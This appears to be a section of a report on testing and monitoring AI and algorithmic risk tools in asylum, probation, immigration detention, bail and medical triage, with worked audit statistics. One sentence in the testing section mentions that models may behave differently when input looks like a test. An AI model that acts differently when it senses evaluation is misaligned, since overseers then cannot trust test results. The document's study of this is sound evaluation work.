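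In a better test, two asylum specialists read the interview transcript before seeing the summary and independently list every fact that could raise or lower the claimant's risk. They then check which of those facts are missing or distorted in the summary, and count all other errors separately. Suppose they do this for 100 summaries from each of two tools.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a fact that raises the claimant's risk | 8 | 2 |
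| Omits a fact that lowers the claimant's risk | 0 | 3 |
| Contains only harmless errors | 1 | 15 |
| **Summaries with any error** | **9** | **20** |

Tool A produces fewer than half as many faulty summaries as Tool B, but it is four times as likely to hide a danger. If wrongful removal is the worse error, the authority should prefer Tool B.

Omitting a fact from a summary matters more when it changes the decision. At a 10:1 ratio, a claimant loses protection if leaving out an arrest lowers a caseworker's estimate from 12% to 7%, but not if it lowers the estimate from 60% to 50%. The developer can measure an omission's effect by giving some caseworkers the summary with the fact and others the same summary without it, then comparing their estimates.

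The test also needs a large sample, because finding no serious omissions in 100 summaries is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

### The Home Office pilot

The official pilot did not separate errors in this way. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists read every summary before caseworkers used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Nobody can tell from that figure how many of those summaries omitted something that affected the claimant's risk.

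The summaries cut the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts by an average of 23 minutes per case, or 32%. A check of a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tool. However, 23% of the 26 survey respondents, which would be six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. Some also complained that the summaries didn't show where each fact came from in transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more.

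The finding on decision quality applies only to summaries that specialists had already approved. The Open Rights Group found that, in live use, Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026, and that the error rate in those checks was higher than in the pilot. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, puts the live error rate at 45 failures in 203 summaries, or 22%. The Home Office has not published the marking form, so the checkers may have used a stricter standard than in the pilot, and the failures may include harmless errors.

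The Home Office defends the tools by saying that trained caseworkers make every decision. It told WIRED that staff cannot use the tools in isolation and that it will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). But *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing co-written by an Open Rights Group campaigner, reports that caseworkers don't have to check a summary against the transcript. A caseworker who relies on the summary has no reason to look for a fact it omits.

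Even a tool without a threshold involves a trade-off between harms. Saving 23 minutes on each of 100 cases frees about 38 hours of staff time. If three of the 100 summaries caused wrongful refusals, the authority would be accepting one wrongful refusal for every 13 hours saved. The real number could be zero, but the published evidence is too limited to show that. An authority should have an estimate of this number before it decides to use such a tool for every claim.

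### What the tests can miss

Most of these studies used invented or simplified cases. A written triage case usually states the important symptoms clearly, but a frightened caller may leave them out, so a model could follow the ratio in the test and still miss emergencies after deployment. The developer should include real messages and transcripts in the test where privacy rules allow.

Experts also disagree about the right answers. This is a problem for checking calibration or miss rates, but not for estimating the implied ratio, which compares the model with itself. The main triage analysis left out the cases that physicians were unsure about, where the cost ratio often matters most. A developer can keep these cases, report the results under each expert's answers, and see whether the conclusion changes.

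In Verfassungsblog, Hertz, Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen call for independent validation of any AI tool used in asylum cases. Specialists can agree on much of what a claimant said in an interview, so the accuracy of a summary is testable even when the accuracy of the final decision is not.

Models may also behave differently when their input looks like a test. A silent trial runs the system on real cases instead of invented patients, and staff make decisions without seeing its output. This gives the model fewer cues that it is being tested.

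## Checking in use that the asymmetry holds

A silent trial ends when staff start to see the system's recommendations. From then on, what happens to a claimant or a patient also depends on the software around the model, the settings officials choose, and how often staff disagree with the system. Any of these can change the balance between misses and false alarms, even if the model hasn't changed since the developer tested it.

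In the earlier group of 1,000 asylum claimants, 600 have a 2% risk of persecution, 250 have an 8% risk and 150 have a 40% risk. A tool that correctly applies a 10:1 ratio recommends protecting the 150 and removing everyone else. Suppose caseworkers reject 30% of the recommendations to protect and 2% of the recommendations to remove, and have no information beyond the tool's inputs.

| | Tool's recommendations | Final decisions |
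|---|---|---|
| People protected | 150 | 122 |
| Wrongful removals | 32 | 49 |

Wrongful removals rose by half, even though the caseworkers disagreed with the tool in only 62 of the 1,000 cases. Retesting the model would still give a ratio of 10:1. Reviewers would have to check the final decisions to find the problem, and each step leading to them to find where it came from.

### The Dutch probation tool: a sound formula in faulty software

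The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges on how likely suspects and offenders are to commit another crime. In 2018 it began using OxRec, a formula from Oxford University that estimates this risk from 13 characteristics, such as age, income and drug use. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, an investigation by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), found that staff used OxRec about 43,500 times a year.

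The inspectorate read the program code and found three faults, all dating from 2018. The software swapped two formulas, applying the one for prisoners to non-prisoners and the one for non-prisoners to prisoners. It treated prisoners held for less than six months as non-prisoners, which happened to cancel out the swap for that group. It also gave drug problems too little weight in forecasts of general reoffending. As a result, the scores were too low for most prisoners and too high for most other people. Separately, the service had left out a question about severe mental illness, so OxRec scored everyone as if they had none.

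To estimate the effect, the inspectorate ran the correct and faulty versions on all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers and compared the resulting labels of low, medium or high risk.

| Forecast | Right label | Label too low | Label too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent reoffending | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), rounds the first error rate up to "approximately a quarter" of recommendations. But the percentages describe possible sets of answers, and some sets are far more common among real people than others. Three of OxRec's four categories for time in detention are for six months or longer, so counting every combination once gives heavy weight to long-term prisoners, whose risk the swap understated. The service's clients also include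 suspects and people sentenced without prison, so the share of labels that were too high may have been larger than the table suggests. Running both versions on one year of stored cases would show the actual share.

The swap also unintentionally gave the two groups different thresholds for the "high risk" label, which OxRec applies when the chance of reoffending is above 50%. Errors close to the simulation's averages would take 5 percentage points off a prisoner's score and add 6 to someone else's. The prisoner would then get the label only if the correct score was above 55%, while the other person would get it above 44%.

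### Why nobody noticed, and what would have found it

Before the service adopted OxRec, the tool's developers tested the formula on 15,401 Dutch people. It predicted less well than in Sweden, where the original data came from, and they lowered all the scores to match Dutch reoffending rates. This was a reasonable test of the model, but the service did too little testing of its own software, so for more than seven years it used a different calculation from the one the developers had validated.

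It was hard for staff to notice the fault because they often never learn whether someone reoffends. The software showed them OxRec's result immediately before asking for their own conclusion, and a training podcast compared their unaided judgement to tossing a coin. Their conclusions matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. Staff were agreeing with wrong scores, though a manager might have taken the agreement as a sign that the tool worked.

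Recalculating a few cases by hand would have been enough to reveal the errors. The formula and its weights were public, so anyone outside the software team could have put 20 cases into a spreadsheet and compared the answers. If wrong labels were as common as in the simulation, 20 cases would have had a 99% chance of including at least one wrong label for general reoffending. Comparing the percentages would have worked even better, because the inspectorate found that none of them was exactly right.

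The inspectorate told the service's directors its first findings in July 2025. The directors had the swap repaired that autumn but did not pause OxRec until 12 February 2026, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's letter to parliament. The ministry says a responsible pause took time to prepare. At the usual rate, staff would have used OxRec about 25,000 times in the seven months before the pause. They now assess risk without it and have colleagues check their advice. The service intends to resume using OxRec once it has made all the improvements, and the ministry expected to update parliament in autumn 2026.

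The ministry also states that nobody can now establish whether the errors changed any past advice, because nobody can reconstruct what each officer would otherwise have concluded. The service could have avoided this by having officers record their own estimate before they saw the score.

### The US detention tool: a missing option

The Dutch scores were wrong by accident. In US immigration detention, officials deliberately changed what the scores led to.

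In 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide. The tool rates whether a person is likely to abscond or endanger the public. It could originally recommend release, detention with the option of bond (a payment that secures release until the case is over), detention without bond, or a decision by a supervisor. Its method was not public until *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) described it.

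*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020), a separate analysis of 33,413 New York cases, shows that ICE removed the tool's bond recommendation in February 2015 and its release recommendation in June 2017. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the tool could still refer cases to a supervisor but did so two-thirds less often than before, and that it recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

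Before the 2017 change, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people it rated as low risk. Between June 2017 and September 2019 it released 4%, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022). The New York Civil Liberties Union's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al* gives the second figure as 3%.

In these decisions, a miss is releasing someone who absconds or harms others, and a false alarm is detaining someone who would have done neither. A tool that never recommends release, however low the risk, effectively has a detention threshold of zero and weights a miss infinitely more than a false alarm. ICE had also made the tool's scoring harsher over the years, but testing the scores alone would not have revealed that the tool had stopped recommending release. It could correctly rate someone as a low risk for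 both absconding and harming others and still recommend detention.

### Fewer overrides, worse decisions

ICE judged the tool by how often supervisors overrode it. Koulish and Evans found that for people who posed a low risk to public safety, the override rate rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, as supervisors rejected recommendations to release. The rate dropped quickly in June, when the tool stopped recommending release. By ICE's measure, the tool had improved, but only because ICE had changed it to agree with its staff.

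Later decisions by other officials were a better check. According to the lawsuit's figures, reported by The Intercept, the New York office departed from the tool's recommendation in less than 1% of cases after 2017, yet immigration judges later granted bond to about 40% of the people ICE detained. The judges may have had more evidence than ICE did, so 40% is not an exact false alarm rate, but the gap is still far too large for an agency to ignore.

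The NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders sued in 2020 in *Velesaca v. Decker*, and the court ordered ICE to consider release or bond for each person. The plaintiffs soon complained that ICE was still using the 2017 version of the tool, as the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* describes. In a March 2022 settlement, the New York office agreed to consider release in every covered case, document each assessment and send regular data to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

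Practice hardly changed. From March 2022 to February 2025, 0.8% of cases ended in release and 0.4% in an offer of bond, according to City Limits. On 7 August 2025, federal judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered ICE to comply. He wrote that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way", Newsday reports. His order requires a compliance plan and adds a day of monitoring for every day ICE fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. ICE could have filled in every required form and still detained almost everyone. The breach came to light because the settlement also required ICE to hand over its results.

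By then ICE had gone further. Its memo of 8 July 2025 declared that everyone the law treats as an "applicant for admission" must stay in detention unless ICE grants parole, and cannot have a bond hearing (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*). Villagran's *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (2026) reports that hundreds of federal judges have ruled against the policy. On 1 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the government may hold tens of thousands of people this way (CBS News, *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy*, 2026). If the policy stands, it will deny those people bond hearings and remove some of the public's best evidence of how often ICE detains people needlessly.

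### Does advice improve a judge's decisions?

Even if a tool's software works and its settings are honest, the people who receive its advice may not make better decisions. The most direct way to find out is to give the advice in some cases, withhold it in others, and compare the decisions.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release each arrested person on a promise to return or require cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge also saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses the person's age and criminal history. The data covered 1,891 first arrests. A miss meant releasing someone who was later arrested for a new crime, and a false alarm meant requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime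 if released.

The judge agreed with the tool about 6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation. But the advice had no statistically significant effect on the share of wrong decisions, misses or false alarms.

Random assignment makes it possible to count false alarms here, even though nobody knows what the people who had to post bail would have done if released without it. Some invented figures show how.

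| Per 1,000 cases | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested for a new crime | 175 | 155 |
| Released, no new crime | 525 | 495 |
| Cash bail, behaviour if released unknown | 300 | 350 |

Because advice was assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. With advice, the judge released 30 fewer of them, so 30 more must have faced bail needlessly. The advice prevented 20 misses and caused 30 false alarms, so it is worth giving only if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. An evaluator can work this out without knowing how many of the 300 or the 350 would have offended.

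Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the tool alone would do better than the judge. It was harsher than the judge and would have required needless bail more often. Since nobody followed the tool automatically, they could calculate only a range for its errors. The judge was clearly better if a needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. Below that ratio, they could not tell which was better. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio they tested, from 100:1 to 1:100.

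The comparison is inconclusive for the many officials who think a missed crime is worse than needless bail. The 1.78 figure also can't be used to decide whether to show judges the advice, because it compares the judge with the tool acting alone. So far, there is no good evidence that the tool improved decisions in the one county studied. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, so the full data could still reveal a small benefit or harm.

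### Physicians and planted errors

Physicians who use language models may disagree with them too little, unlike the Wisconsin judge, who often disagreed with the tool. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 44 physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases with a language model's advice. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others, whose advice contained no planted errors.

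The trial shows that training and the freedom to disagree were not enough to protect physicians from bad AI advice. This matters for every system whose safety case depends on a person making the final decision. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial does not show whether physicians would do better without it.

When a hospital plants errors in routine work to test its reviewers, it should plant both false alarms and misses, and report the results for each separately. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the false alarms but only 30% of the misses. They may have caught more than half of all the planted errors while letting through most of the misses, which are the more dangerous kind. This could easily happen, because reviewers are more likely to question a recommendation to send someone to hospital than a recommendation to do nothing.

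### Outcomes that nobody sees

Monitoring is difficult because the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can observe, a problem known as *selective labels*. A court learns whether the people it released reoffended but not whether the people it detained would have. A system that wrongly detains someone therefore produces no evidence of the mistake. If the developer retrains it only on data from released people, it may keep making the same mistake.

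The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of the cases the system did not flag. A triage line can phone a random sample of the callers it told to stay at home, preferably within hours. An asylum authority can give a random sample of refused claimants a full second review by an official who has not seen the first decision or any AI output. It should do this before removal, while a mistake is still easy to correct. The review shows whether the refusal fits the evidence, but not whether the claimant would have faced persecution.

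Courts can't use the same method for detention, because another review does not show what a detained person would have done if released. Releasing people at random would show this, but it would put the public at risk and leave it to chance who goes to jail. An evaluator can instead calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest error rates that fit the known facts.

Suppose a strict judge hears 1,000 cases and detains 300 people. Any number of them might have stayed out of trouble if released, so the number of false alarms is between 0 and 300. That range is too wide to be useful, but differences between judges can narrow it. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and a more lenient judge hears 1,000 similar ones.

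| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 900 |
| Released and reoffended | 140 | 198 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 560 | 702 |
| Detained | 300 | 100 |

The lenient judge's results show that at least 702 people in every 1,000 would not reoffend. The total could be as high as 802 if none of the 100 people that judge detained would have reoffended. The strict judge released only 560 such people, and so raised between 142 and 242 false alarms.

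The comparison also shows how the final decisions weigh misses against false alarms. By detaining more people, the strict judge avoided 58 misses and caused 142 extra false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If the legislature thinks the two are equally bad, the strict judge is detaining too many people, regardless of any risk score.

All this depends on the two judges having similar cases. If the strict judge hears more serious ones, the difference in outcomes may reflect the defendants rather than the judges. The method is also of little use for asylum cases, where hardly any outcomes are known. When adjudicators differ widely in how many claims they accept, some of them are probably wrong, but the differences don't show which.

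### How many clean audits are enough?

The worst errors are often rare, so an audit can easily find none when some exist. Suppose an authority reviews a random sample of 3,000 removal decisions and finds no wrongful ones. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean result would be

**0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05**

The authority can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. In general, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases audited. The table applies this formula to an authority that removes 50,000 people a year.

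| Cases audited, none wrongful | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Wrongful removals this would allow each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 150 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 15 |

Even after 3,000 clean reviews, the authority could be wrongly removing 50 people a year. The live checks of the UK Home Office's asylum summaries covered 203 cases. If they had found no failures, the true failure rate could still have been about 1.5%.

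A single error weakens the conclusion considerably. One wrongful removal among 3,000 cases raises the limit to about 1 in 630, and two raise it to about 1 in 480. An authority should fix the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good understates the error rate.

These figures assume that the auditors never overlook a wrongful removal. If they catch half, 3,000 reviews that find none support a limit of only 1 in 500. The authority can measure the share they catch by adding to the audit some old cases in which a court overturned the refusal, without telling the auditors which they are.

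An audit can find more errors from the same number of cases if it samples more heavily where the tool estimated a higher risk. Suppose an authority has made 10,000 removal decisions, and the tool put the risk below 1% in 9,000 of them and between 5% and 9% in the rest. If 9 removals in the first group and 20 in the second are wrongful, a simple random audit of 500 cases would find one or two. An audit of 250 from each group would find about five. To estimate the total, the authority would count each error from the first group as 36 and each from the second as 4. It should still sample the first group, because that group contains the tool's most confident errors.

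### A monitoring routine

An organisation can combine these checks into a routine with four parts.

1. **Recompute a sample of outputs independently.** Every month, and after every update, someone outside the software team recalculates perhaps 50 outputs from the stored inputs and compares them with what staff actually saw. A language model's answers may vary from run to run, so the checker should repeat each case several times and look for a shift in the probabilities or in the share of cases above the threshold.

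2. **Log every threshold change.** The log should also cover changes to prompts, model versions, risk labels and the list of possible recommendations. Each entry names the person who approved the change and gives the expected number of extra misses and false alarms. Under this rule, ICE would have had to write down how many low-risk people it expected to detain before it removed the release option.

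3. **Track overrides in each direction.** In the asylum example at the start of this section, an overall override rate of 6% concealed the rejection of 30% of recommendations to protect. A sudden fall in overrides deserves as much attention as a rise. Staff should record their own estimate before they see the system's, at least in a random sample of cases, so that the organisation can tell agreement from deference.

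4. **Set a condition for suspension in advance.** Any unexplained difference in the recomputed outputs should stop the system until someone finds the cause. For errors that turn up in audits, the organisation has to choose a number.

Choosing that number can go wrong in two ways, one more harmful than the other, just like the decisions the system advises on. Suppose an authority audits 250 removal decisions a month and can tolerate at most 1 wrongful removal in 1,000 from a working system. It wants to notice quickly if the rate rises to 1 in 100.

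| Suspend after finding in one month | Chance of a needless suspension in a year, at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of suspending in the first month, at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 wrongful removals | 28% | 71% |
| 3 wrongful removals | 3% | 46% |

For removals, the lower trigger seems clearly better. A needless suspension delays some cases, and the authority can catch up later, while another month of using a faulty system could send people to persecution. The suspension has to cover removals as well as the software, because people already booked on flights could otherwise still be removed.

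The EU's AI Act will require the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to stop it, but that helps little if they have nothing to replace it with. The Dutch probation service took seven months to pause OxRec, even though its staff already knew how to assess risk without it. Stopping would be harder for a triage line, because patients keep calling while the system is off. The line needs a replacement, such as nurses working from a written protocol, and its staff should practise using it before the system goes live.
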